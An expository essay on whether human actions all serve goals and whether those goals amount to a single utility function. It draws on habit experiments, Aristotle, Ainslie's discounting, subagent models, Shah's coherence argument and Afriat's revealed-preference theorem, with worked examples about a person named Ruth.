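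Of the 107 students in this experiment, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups pressed much less for the treasure that had become costly, and the extra training did not significantly change how much they cut back. A statistical method sorted 71 participants into a group that adjusted strongly, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days. Most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. A few of the 36 never pressed for the costly treasure in the test, and the method misclassified them only because they had hardly pressed for anything beforehand.

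Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that people who still rated the costly treasure as relatively pleasant changed their behaviour less (a correlation of 0.32). When they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, they found similar but weaker correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, between the change in behaviour and how far the snack had lost its appeal. These correlations are modest, and the researchers didn't run a comparison group with food, but they are enough to undermine the claim that one day of key-pressing creates a habit. They don't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues still think people have them, but that people who can respond at their own pace have time to override a habit, so this kind of test would miss it.

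Other researchers have had more success by training people for longer or by using associations that people already have. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave 133 people a phone game that they could open whenever they liked to search for gold worth real money. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, a message announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Opening the game also cost a little gold each time. Their estimates imply that, compared with the day before, players used the game about 88% less after short training and 72% to 77% less after long training.

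Longer practice made people less responsive, but even after ten days they mostly stopped when there was nothing to gain. The effect also disappeared when Gera and colleagues scored each player on how far they had adjusted, as the two averages were almost identical. Some of the remaining visits may have had a purpose. Players had to open the game at least five times a day, and the researchers suspect that some kept paying to open it to make sure they stayed in the study.

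Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, studied habits using the lifelong association of green with "go" and red with "stop". In their first experiment, 50 students had to press a key for one coloured light and hold back for another, and then the colours swapped roles. Students who saw red and green did worse when green meant stop, while students who saw blue and purple did equally well either way. In later experiments, telling people how well they were doing didn't remove the difference for red and green, but combining this with a cash incentive did.

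The students knew the rule and were trying to follow it, so it is odd to say that they pressed for green because they wanted to. But the experiment changed only the rule, and nothing lost its value, so it tests how easily people can replace one response with another. The effect of the money suggests that they can if they try hard enough.

Time pressure makes this kind of error easier to see. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and others, participants learned which key to press for each of four symbols, in one session or over four days, and then had to swap the keys for two of them. After longer practice, people pressed the old key more often, but only when they had to answer very quickly. With a little more time, they pressed the correct key. This is better evidence for habits than the snack experiments, because it shows both the effect of practice and why slower tests tend to miss it.

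### Asking people why they did it

*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that people can report accurately why they acted, so we may not be able to learn which habits have goals just by asking. The participants included 112 American college students who drank coffee. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, they said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in leading them to have a cup. They then recorded their tiredness and their coffee every two hours for a week, and habit predicted their drinking just as well as tiredness did. A separate experiment with 809 adults found a similar gap in how people explained helping others, and the gap remained when the researchers paid people to be accurate.

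People who say they drank coffee because they were tired presumably mean that they drank it to wake up, although tiredness itself isn't a goal. One reason for the mistake may be that people remember their plans, since planning takes conscious attention and habit often doesn't, as *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests. In *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, Wood proposes that the same impression may explain why some researchers still think habits depend on goals. That may be so, but it wouldn't show that those researchers are wrong.

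These results give some support to Carruthers's claim that a person who makes coffee every morning may cite a goal that played no part in it. They don't prove it for any particular morning, because someone who reliably wants coffee at nine o'clock would also drink it in a predictable setting, whether or not they were tired. But they do mean that a sincere answer to "Why did you do that?" is poor evidence of a goal when the action is routine. That strengthens the case against Leverage Research's method, which relied on such answers (and people may even adopt a goal after naming it).

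### An old goal or no goal?

When Ruth carries her teabag to the empty corner, someone could say that she has an old goal she hasn't yet updated, which may mean that she is acting on an outdated belief about where the bin is. *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips* (Buabang and colleagues, 2023) tested an idea like this. Participants learned which responses led to which outcomes, over one day or four, and then the experimenters reversed two of the pairings. After longer training and under time pressure, people made more slips, and they also reported more of the old pairings that matched those slips. We would expect this if people slip because they rely on old information.

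We should also expect this if practice strengthens both the old response and the old memory, without the memory causing the response. Better evidence comes from some participants who correctly repeated well-practised responses while reporting the wrong outcomes for them. If their responses had depended on the outcomes they expected, they should have got the responses wrong too. The out-of-date belief is therefore a testable alternative to the habit explanation, and some of its predictions seem to have failed.

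Kruglanski and Szumowska's suggestion that a familiar situation activates an old goal is harder to test. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, asks whether it predicts any behaviour that we wouldn't expect from a habit without a goal. It can if "goal" is meant literally, because a goal can usually be reached in more than one way. In an example from Eder and Dignath's *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), Tom has a beer after work. If he drinks it to get drunk, he should be willing to have another drink that works as well. If he ignores the alternatives and reaches for a beer even when it is alcohol-free, he is probably not doing it to get drunk.

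A defender could reply that Tom's goal is to have a beer, or to lift that glass at that time of day. But the more closely the goal matches the movement, the fewer other ways there are to reach it, and the less it predicts. A goal of doing exactly what he does would fit anything Tom did, so calling it "an old goal" would only be another way of calling it a habit.

These experiments are consistent with much of the claim that every mental process serves a reason, at least for deliberate action. When people have time to think and understand that an outcome has become worthless, they mostly stop pursuing it. A routine can also have a goal as a whole even if the person has no separate reason for each step. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli in which a regular tea drinker selects "make tea" as a single action, and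 the steps of filling and pouring then run automatically.

But fast, well-practised slips are probably exceptions if "reason" means the person's own reason at the time. The habits behind them may still have a function, since people learned them by being rewarded. And even if Ruth goes to the empty corner because of an old goal, she wouldn't endorse that goal now. She wants the teabag in the bin and would be annoyed to find it on the floor.

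## If every action has a goal, do the goals fit together?

Suppose Ruth does have a reason of her own for everything she does, even for tapping her foot. It is tempting to conclude that there is some one thing she is after in everything she does. But this is like concluding, from the fact that every father has a child, that there is a child whom all fathers have. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, uses that example to explain the quantifier-shift fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring the second of these claims from the first:

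- For every action, there is some end that it aims at.
- There is some end that every action aims at.

People can make the same mistake about rankings. Suppose Ruth chooses a run over a night in on Monday, a night in over a party on Tuesday, and a party over a run on Wednesday. For each choice, there is a ranking on which she took the better option. But no single ranking fits all three choices, because it would have to put a run above a night in, a night in above a party, and a party above a run.

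### Aristotle's highest good

The best-known dispute about this fallacy concerns the opening of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which says that every action and pursuit seems to aim at some good, and that people have rightly called the good "that at which all things aim". A little later, Aristotle discusses a single end for which we want everything else. Anscombe, in *Intention*, and the philosopher Peter Geach both accused him of the fallacy. On Anscombe's reading, he saw that every chain of means and ends must stop somewhere and wrongly inferred that they all stop at the same place.

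Green defends Aristotle's first remark by taking "the good" to mean goodness in general, which relates to particular goods roughly as colour relates to red. All of Ruth's jumpers have a colour, but they needn't have the same one. Similarly, everything she aims at might be good without there being one good thing she always aims at.

The later passage is harder to defend. Aristotle says, roughly, that if there is an end we want for itself and for which we want everything else, and if we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end is the best good. His critics think he uses the second "if" to prove the first. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, treats them as separate assumptions and proves that together they single out one end. Suppose Ruth pursues all her other ends for the sake of happiness. By the second assumption, she has some end that she doesn't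 pursue for the sake of another, and this can only be happiness. She also can't have a second end for which she pursues everything else, because she would then pursue happiness for the sake of that end.

Vranas does find a subtler mistake. Aristotle supports the second assumption by saying that our choices would otherwise go on without limit and leave desire empty, but they could instead form a circle. Ruth might run in order to sleep well, sleep well in order to have energy, and want energy in order to run. Green thinks Aristotle meant to exclude such circles because they give action nothing to aim at. That seems right if Ruth values each thing only as a means to the next, but she may enjoy running for its own sake.

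The *Nicomachean Ethics* may not require a single highest end. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* (2020) suggests that Aristotle was thinking of a branching tree of pursuits with one end at the top, and left open whether there are other trees with different ends at the top.

These readings may clear Aristotle, but they don't help show that a person's reasons fit together, because they either assume a single highest end or allow for several. Vranas points out that Aristotle does begin to argue for a single end, saying that bridle-making serves horsemanship, horsemanship serves generalship, and political science directs them all. This reasonably describes how a city organises its skills, but it gives us little reason to think that Ruth's wish for rest serves her wish for company, or that both serve something else.

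Even if Ruth did everything for the sake of happiness, we might not know how she would choose. Some scholars, including John Finnis, think that happiness, as Aristotle understood it, is a state that includes our other ends. If Ruth's happiness consists of health, rest and company, we still need to know how much rest she would give up for company. On the other hand, she could have a utility function without having a single highest end. She could want all three for their own sakes, as long as she traded them off consistently.

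### Three drives and one evening

As an example of this weighing, suppose Ruth has drives for fitness, rest and company. She can go for a run (R), stay at home (H) or go to a party (P). A drive "ranks" these options only in the sense that some would satisfy it better than others.

| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | R | H | P |
| Rest | H | P | R |
| Company | P | R | H |

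Each drive has a consistent ranking of the options. The party is worst for Ruth's fitness because she would drink and stay up late, and running is better for company than staying at home because she might meet a neighbour.

Suppose first that Ruth follows the majority of her drives. Running beats staying at home by two drives to one, staying at home beats the party by two to one, and the party beats running by two to one. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

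What Ruth does would then depend on the order in which she thinks about her options. If she compares running with staying at home first, running wins, but then it loses to the party. If she starts with home and the party, she ends up running, and if she starts with the party and running, she ends up at home. The option she leaves until last always wins. (A cycle like this might also let someone charge her for trades that bring her back to where she started, which is the idea behind money pumps.)

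Suppose instead that Ruth prefers one option to another only when all three drives agree. They disagree about every pair, so she has no preferences among the three options. To test whether she is indifferent, we can add a run in sunshine, which all three drives rank just above an ordinary run. The drives still disagree about whether the sunny run is better than staying at home. If Ruth were indifferent between staying at home and each kind of run, she would also be indifferent between the two runs, but she prefers the sunny one. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, so she has no utility function in the usual sense.

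A third method is to give each drive's options 2, 1 and 0 points, multiply the points by a weight for that drive, and add up the results. With weights of 2 for fitness, 1 for rest and 1 for company:

- Running scores 2×2 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 5.
- Staying at home scores 2×1 + 1×2 + 1×0 = 4.
- The party scores 2×0 + 1×1 + 1×2 = 3.

This does give a complete and transitive ranking of R, H, P. But Ruth's same drives give a different ranking if the weights change. If company has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, the party scores 5, running 4 and staying at home 3, so the ranking is P, R, H. With equal weights, all three options score 3.

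To rank the options by all three drives, we need to know how far apart the options are for each drive, as well as how much each drive counts against the others. The points place each drive's middle option exactly halfway between its best and worst, but we can't tell from the order whether it belongs there. Suppose that for fitness, staying at home is nearly as good as running and should get 1.9 points. With the first set of weights, it would then score 5.8 and beat running.

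The fact that Ruth acts doesn't show that she has settled this. If she followed the majority of her drives, she would do exactly one thing every evening, and her preferences would still go round in a circle. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), argues that people have practical grounds for thinking of themselves as unified, since they may want many things but have to do one of them. This is a good point, but only about a single evening, when Ruth can't both run and stay at home.

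### Bargaining with oneself over time

People often settle the same conflict between goals differently from one hour to the next. In an example from *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026), a dieter orders a healthy salad and later gives in to a rich dessert. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such reversals by how people discount delayed rewards. On the curve he uses in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience.

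We can apply this to Ruth with some made-up numbers. An evening on the sofa is worth 5 to her and starts at six o'clock. A run is worth 10, but the benefit comes at eleven, when she sleeps well. Let k be 0.9 per hour. At eight in the morning, the sofa is ten hours away and is worth 5/10 = 0.5, while the benefit of the run is fifteen hours away and worth 10/14.5, or about 0.69, so she plans to run. At six o'clock, the sofa is worth its full 5 and the run is worth only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so she sits down with her phone.

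She has learned nothing new during the day, and neither reward has changed in size. If she discounted them by a constant percentage per hour, each passing hour would raise both values by the same factor, so she wouldn't change her mind. With Ainslie's curve, her ranking at six differs from her ranking at eight, though each may be consistent on its own.

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described people as having a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer". If the mind has this structure, we might take the planner's ranking as Ruth's own. Ainslie thinks there is no need for a separate planner, or for parts of the brain with incompatible goals. People start out very impatient, and he argues that they have to learn the patience a planner would already have. On his account, the conflict comes from valuing the same rewards at different distances in time, so we can't resolve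 it by finding the part of Ruth that has the right values.

Ainslie thinks people become more patient by treating similar choices as a group. For example, four rewards of 10 might arrive after 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. On his curve, with k at 0.9, the first is worth 1.0 now and all four together are worth 2.15. On a curve that falls by a constant percentage per unit of time and also values the first at 1.0, the four are worth only 1.11. So on Ainslie's curve, distant rewards can together compete with an immediate temptation.

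Some experimental evidence supports this. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Far more students took the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing amounts of sugar water for three trials at a time, so the students were probably not just following a social norm about thrift.

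In these comparisons, the experimenters grouped the choices. Ruth would have to do it herself, by taking what she does tonight as a sign of what she will do on later evenings. If she expects that running tonight will lead her to keep running, she can count the value of all those runs in tonight's choice, and that may be enough to get her off the sofa. If she expects to give up running even if she goes tonight, one run is worth very little and she stays in. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Ainslie accepts that, because of this kind of bargaining, we can't predict a unique preference from a person's incentives. Two people with the same desires and impatience could behave differently because one of them trusts herself more.

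### Can the parts trade their way to one ranking?

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) proposes a different model of a divided mind. It suggests that in most situations people behave roughly like a committee of subagents who each maximise a utility function and must all agree to any change. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it wouldn't swap one topping for the other.

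Such a committee has incomplete preferences, but they contain no cycles. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, match those of some committee like this. He thinks this gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents with competing wants, but that claim goes further than the result. A woman who can't decide whether she would rather be a vet or a violinist, and so stays in whichever career she has, behaves like a committee, but she might just find the two careers hard to compare.

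The unanimity rule also seems too strict for people. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that acting against one's better judgement looks more like a tug-of-war than a vote that must be unanimous. Another suggested that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree. This is more realistic, but we then have to ask what makes a subagent strong enough, which is much like asking how much weight a drive has.

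Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable these committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that subagents who can block each other can gain from a deal. Their example is two friends choosing pizza toppings, but we can use Ruth's drives and the sunny run instead, leaving out the party.

Suppose that on ten evenings Ruth has planned an ordinary run but could stay at home instead. On another twenty evenings she is at home but could go for a run in sunshine. If every drive has a veto, her drives for fitness and company would block the first swap and her drive for rest would block the second, so she ends up with ten ordinary runs and twenty evenings at home.

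Suppose fitness and company give up their veto on the first swap, and a coin toss at the start decides whether rest gives up its veto on the second. Ruth will stay at home on the ten evenings when she had planned a run. Of the other twenty evenings, she will spend an average of ten on sunny runs and ten at home. On average, she still has twenty evenings at home, but her ten runs are now sunny instead of ordinary, and every drive does better. The coin toss matters because, if rest always gave up its veto, Ruth would have only ten evenings at home, and rest might do worse than before.

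Wentworth and Lorell conclude from arguments like this that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them and become a utility maximiser. They count a system as a utility maximiser even if some preferences are missing, as long as the gaps can be treated as ties without contradiction. By that standard, Ruth already has a utility function over her original three options when each drive has a veto, because we can assign all three the same number. But that function wouldn't help us predict what she does.

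The deal also requires a good deal from her drives:

- They have to keep to it. When the sunny run comes up and Ruth is comfortable on the sofa, her wish for rest has to stay out of the way because of a commitment made weeks earlier.
- They need similar expectations about which choices will come up. If they disagree about how often there will be sunshine, there may be no odds for the coin toss that suit all of them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might get round this.
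- Something has to look ahead. In the basic version of the argument, the subagents think only about the present when they accept or reject a swap, but make the deal for the sake of the future. Wentworth and Lorell reply that evolution or a designer could have arranged the deal in advance.
- They have to agree on how to share the gains, without the bargaining breaking down.

Two friends can hold each other to a written contract, but it is less clear what would enforce an agreement involving Ruth's wish for rest. Ainslie's theory offers one possible answer. If Ruth breaks a resolution tonight, she expects to break it again, and so loses the whole series of later benefits. But this only works if she sees tonight as a test case, and she may decide that it is an exception. The argument therefore gives a reason why a mind made of such parts would do better with a single ranking, but little reason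 to think that people's minds have reached one.

Even a successful deal wouldn't show that the ranking existed before the deal. Several deals would usually leave every drive better off, some favouring rest and others fitness. The outcome depends on how the drives bargain, so the same drives could end up with different utility functions.

### Unity of purpose

People clearly are agents, though, and it might seem that they couldn't be if their goals didn't fit together. The philosopher Samir Okasha defends a version of this idea in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists often describe an organism as if it were an agent with a goal, for example by saying that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold. Okasha thinks this is apt only when the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and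 reproducing). He calls this "unity of purpose".

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes organisms that partly fail this test. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves the fly with far fewer working sperm, but the genes spread because the sperm that survive carry them. An ant infected by a parasite called the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs to get inside a sheep, but the ant would be better off on the ground. In each case, a biologist who assumed that everything the animal does serves one goal would misunderstand it.

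If "reason" means function, these animals are counterexamples to the argument from purposes to a utility function. The fly's mating behaviour and its loss of sperm both have evolved functions, but different ones. Okasha adds that most organisms have evolved ways of suppressing such conflicts, so it is usually fine to treat them as agents.

Okasha thinks unity of purpose is also fundamental to human agency. A person's goals should support each other, or at least not clearly conflict, and the person's actions should tend to further those goals. Minor lapses don't matter, but if someone is divided enough, we can no longer say what they are trying to do. The biologist Robert Trivers has suggested that genetic conflict causes this kind of division, because what helps spread the genes from a person's mother may not help spread those from the father. Okasha calls this idea speculative and takes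 no position on it.

Okasha's standard may still be too demanding for people. Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that our ordinary idea of a human agent allows for a lot of disunity and stops applying only in extreme cases. He also thinks unity comes in degrees, which makes it hard to say when someone has too little of it to be an agent. Wilson's objection seems right in Ruth's case. She plans to run but reads the news instead, and we can easily understand her as someone who wants both to be fit and to sit down.

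Ruth could meet Okasha's standard and still lack a utility function, because goals that rarely conflict may leave some comparisons unsettled. A well-unified animal is easier to describe in this respect than a person. If it has to choose between feeding and hiding from a predator, a biologist can compare the two by how much each would contribute to its fitness. Fitness can't be the common measure for Ruth, because her values needn't match what natural selection favoured. She would need some other way to compare an hour's rest with an hour's company, and the result would have to be the same in the morning as at six o'clock.

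## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

We can write a utility function that matches everything Ruth does, no matter how much her goals conflict. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a method for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was asking whether very intelligent machines would have to pursue goals, but the method works equally well for people.

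Let a history, h, be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let a be any action the person could take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the person would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Ruth scores 1 at every moment, which is the highest possible score. If she came home on Monday and read the news, then reading the news after that history has a utility of 1 and running has a utility of 0. If she came home on Tuesday and went for a run, the values are reversed. These values are consistent because Tuesday's history includes Monday, so it differs from Monday's history. For the same reason, the recipe also works for Ruth's circular choices between a run, a night in and a party.

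Shah applies the recipe to a robot that constantly twitches. If we give each twitch a utility of 1 and everything else 0, the robot is a perfect maximiser. But it doesn't seem to want anything. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might protect its power supply, while this one just twitches. No one can exploit it with a money pump either, since it makes no trades. Shah says the same of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and of one that follows a list of randomly generated actions.

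The trouble with this kind of utility function is that it excludes nothing. We have to know what Ruth would do in every situation before we can write it down, and afterwards it tells us only what we already knew. If she had gone running on Monday, we would have written a different function and still called her a utility maximiser. (A similar trick can make almost any values fit a person's behaviour, if we are free to choose which mistakes the person makes.)

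### Putting limits on the function

Most of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern lotteries, and the recipe contains none. Shah explains that this is the only reason the recipe can make the theorem seem empty. Without lotteries, the axioms require only that the person's ranking of outcomes be transitive. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, we can always meet that requirement by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

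Suppose instead that utility depends only on the final state of the world, not on how it came about. The robot's arm starts on the left, and each twitch moves it to the other side and uses a little charge. After two twitches, the arm is back on the left and the battery has less charge. If more charge is better, the robot would have done better to stay still, so no utility function of this kind fits its behaviour. We need this assumption about charge because a function that gave every state the same utility would fit any behaviour.

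This restriction is too strong for people, who often care how things come about. Ruth may want to keep a promise to her friend, even if the evening would end the same way if she broke it. Shah also thinks utility functions over states leave out some of what matters.

Lotteries restore content differently, by requiring one set of numbers to account for many choices. For example, Ruth's answer about the holiday lottery gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. She should therefore prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 1/2. If she prefers the coin toss, no assignment of utilities to the three cities fits both answers.

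But this works only if the prizes stay the same from one choice to the next. In Allais's draw, someone could say that winning nothing is worse if you have turned down a sure $2,400, and list that outcome as a separate prize. If we give that prize a low enough utility, the popular pair of choices maximises expected utility.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists who study revealed preference avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as an option. When they study shopping, an option is a bundle, meaning a certain quantity of each good. Two pears and four plums are the same option on any day and at any price.

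Even this isn't enough, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists therefore also assume that near any bundle there is another that the shopper would like more. The usual reason is that people want more of at least some goods.

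If Ruth buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, the first is revealed preferred to the second. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought it and spent the change on something else. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

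It is easy to see why someone who maximises an increasing utility function must satisfy GARP. Utility could never rise from one bundle to the next along such a chain, but the last bundle would have to be better than the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the reverse is also true. According to Afriat's theorem, these three statements are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

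- Some complete and transitive ranking fits the purchases, and the shopper is never so satisfied that no nearby bundle would be better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function fits the purchases, and it is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, extra amounts never become more valuable as the shopper gets more).

A utility function "fits" a shopper's purchases if each bundle they bought has at least as much utility as anything else they could have afforded at the time. To find out whether any reasonable function fits, we only need to check whether the purchases satisfy GARP. We can't use a finite set of purchases to test whether the utility function is continuous or concave, because if any reasonable function fits, a continuous and concave one does too.

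Now suppose Ruth buys pears and plums in two different weeks.

| | Price of a pear | Price of a plum | What Ruth buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 pears, 4 plums | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 pears, 2 plums | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she bought two pears and four plums when she could have bought four pears and two plums with £2 to spare, so the bundle she chose is revealed strictly preferred to the other. In week 2 she bought four pears and two plums when she could have bought two pears and four plums, again with £2 to spare, so the revealed preference is reversed. This violates GARP, and no increasing utility function over pears and plums fits both purchases.

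Afriat's theorem also provides a test that a computer can run on thousands of purchases. For each purchase t, it looks for a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which we can think of as the value of an extra pound at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

For Ruth's two weeks, this gives u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Each bundle would have to have lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

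Ruth's purchases conflict because she buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. Buying two pears and six plums in week 2 would also have cost her £10, but wouldn't have created a conflict. She couldn't have afforded that bundle in week 1, when it cost £14, so her first purchase doesn't show how she ranks it. With only two goods, any violation includes two purchases that contradict each other directly, as here. With three or more goods, every pair of purchases can be consistent even though a longer chain forms a cycle, as in the example of Ruth's run, night in and party.

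### Measuring how far purchases are from GARP

Large sets of real purchases rarely satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists measure how close they come, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, we choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. With a lower e, we infer fewer preferences, so fewer can conflict. The CCEI is the highest e at which no violations remain.

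In both weeks, Ruth spent £10 when the other bundle would have cost £8. If e is 0.9, we count bundles that cost up to £9, so each of her purchases is still revealed strictly better than the other, as it is for any e above 0.8. When e is exactly 0.8, the limit is £8, so each bundle is revealed to be at least as good as the other, but neither is revealed strictly better. She could be indifferent between them, so her CCEI is 0.8.

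Economists often say that a shopper with this score wastes 20% of their money. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste must be measured against some goal, and that a shopper who violates GARP has no utility function to provide one. We could instead measure waste by how much the shopper would save by buying the same bundles in the opposite weeks, but this saving doesn't always match the score. Ruth would have saved exactly 20%, paying £16 instead of £20, but only because her example is symmetrical. Echenique gives another pair of purchases with a score of 0.8 where swapping the bundles would save 35%.

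Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, offer a more careful interpretation. Whatever well-behaved utility function we ascribe to Ruth, in at least one week she could have got the same utility for almost 20% less. We can also find a function for which she could never have saved appreciably more than 20%. This answers Echenique's question about what the number means, but the answer concerns the functions we might ascribe to Ruth, and she may not have any of them.

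The score is also a poor measure of how often a shopper is inconsistent. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two sets of tastes and make ten purchases each. Alice follows one set nine times out of ten, and Bob alternates between them. Alice seems much more consistent, but both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict, not on the number of conflicts.

Ruth might also have stopped liking plums between the two weeks. GARP tests whether one unchanging set of tastes fits all of a person's purchases, and Echenique notes that any purchases are compatible with tastes that change enough.

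### The last apple

Ruth's purchases also stop conflicting if we describe them differently. Perhaps she had guests in both weeks and likes to serve them whatever is expensive. Four plums are a treat in week 1 but ordinary in week 2, so we could count them as different options. She would then never have chosen twice between the same two bundles.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple, and then an apple to nothing merely because the basket holds another one. These choices make sense once we know that it is rude to take the last apple. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims,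 values or norms.

The philosopher John Broome saw that this creates a problem for the view that rationality is only a matter of consistent preferences (discussed in Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay at home.

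Maurice's preferences go in a circle. We can remove the circle by splitting staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and cowardly staying at home.

If we allow every such split, nobody can ever have circular preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb could say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" is a different outcome from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". His preferences would then be transitive too, although he seems to be making a plain mistake.

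Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can have a reason to avoid cowardice, so his split is allowed. Fiat's return doesn't depend on which other shares were on offer, so Herb's split isn't. This seems to give the right answers, but it relies on a judgement about what people can reasonably care about, which we can't get from Maurice's or Herb's choices. If we use Broome's rule to find a person's utility function, the result depends on our own values as well as the person's choices.

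That judgement can also be hard to make. In another version of the example, Maurice would stay at home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Filipović argues that before we can say whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, we must decide whether it is rational for Maurice to care, which is what the rule was supposed to help us with.

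Others have tried to do without Broome's judgement. James Dreier suggests asking Maurice about choices he could never face, such as whether he would prefer mountaineering to staying at home if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he wouldn't, his preferences are consistent. But Herb could make his preferences consistent too by giving similar answers about his shares. Mamou (2020), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, replies to Broome that decision theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the person. That may save the theory, but we still need to find out what is relevant to Maurice before we can apply it to him.

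For our purposes, Mamou's approach is the better starting point, because we want to know what Maurice values, whether or not he ought to. We can test a proposed description by changing the feature that is supposed to matter. If Maurice is avoiding cowardice, he should be happy to stay at home when a storm has closed the mountain. Sen's guest should take the last apple when eating alone. If they don't, we should doubt the descriptions. These tests are like those for hidden goals and have the same weakness, which is that someone can redescribe the options after every failure.

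Filipović would rather give up the idea that rationality always requires transitive preferences. On this view, transitivity might apply to choosing shares but not holidays. We would then not need to split Maurice's outcomes, but he would have no utility function over his three holidays.

### Explaining everything by stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists try to explain all changes in behaviour with a single set of tastes, instead of redescribing outcomes case by case. They suggested treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as the same from year to year and from person to person. When people behave differently, an economist should look for differences in prices and incomes.

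To make this work, they used a broad idea of price. On their account, people use the things they buy, together with time and skill, to produce what they ultimately want. Someone who listens to a lot of good music, for example, often comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to the listener becoming better at appreciating music, rather than to a change in taste. An hour of listening now produces more appreciation, which lowers the price of appreciation, so the listener chooses more of it.

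They think heroin works the other way. Past use makes it harder to get the same euphoria, so euphoria becomes more expensive. People determined to have it may take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. They also argue that people keep buying new clothes because they have a constant desire for social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide.

Stigler and Becker call their own hypothesis "trivial", because it only tells economists to apply standard economics as widely as possible. They also call it demanding, because economists can no longer end an explanation by saying that tastes changed. They complain that changing tastes can explain anything, but their own explanations can have the same problem. For example, they explain why someone listens to more music by saying that the person has become more skilled at appreciating it. Nobody can observe that skill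 directly. If our only evidence for it is that the person listens more, we have explained no more than if we had said that their tastes changed, so the theory must also predict something besides the extra listening.

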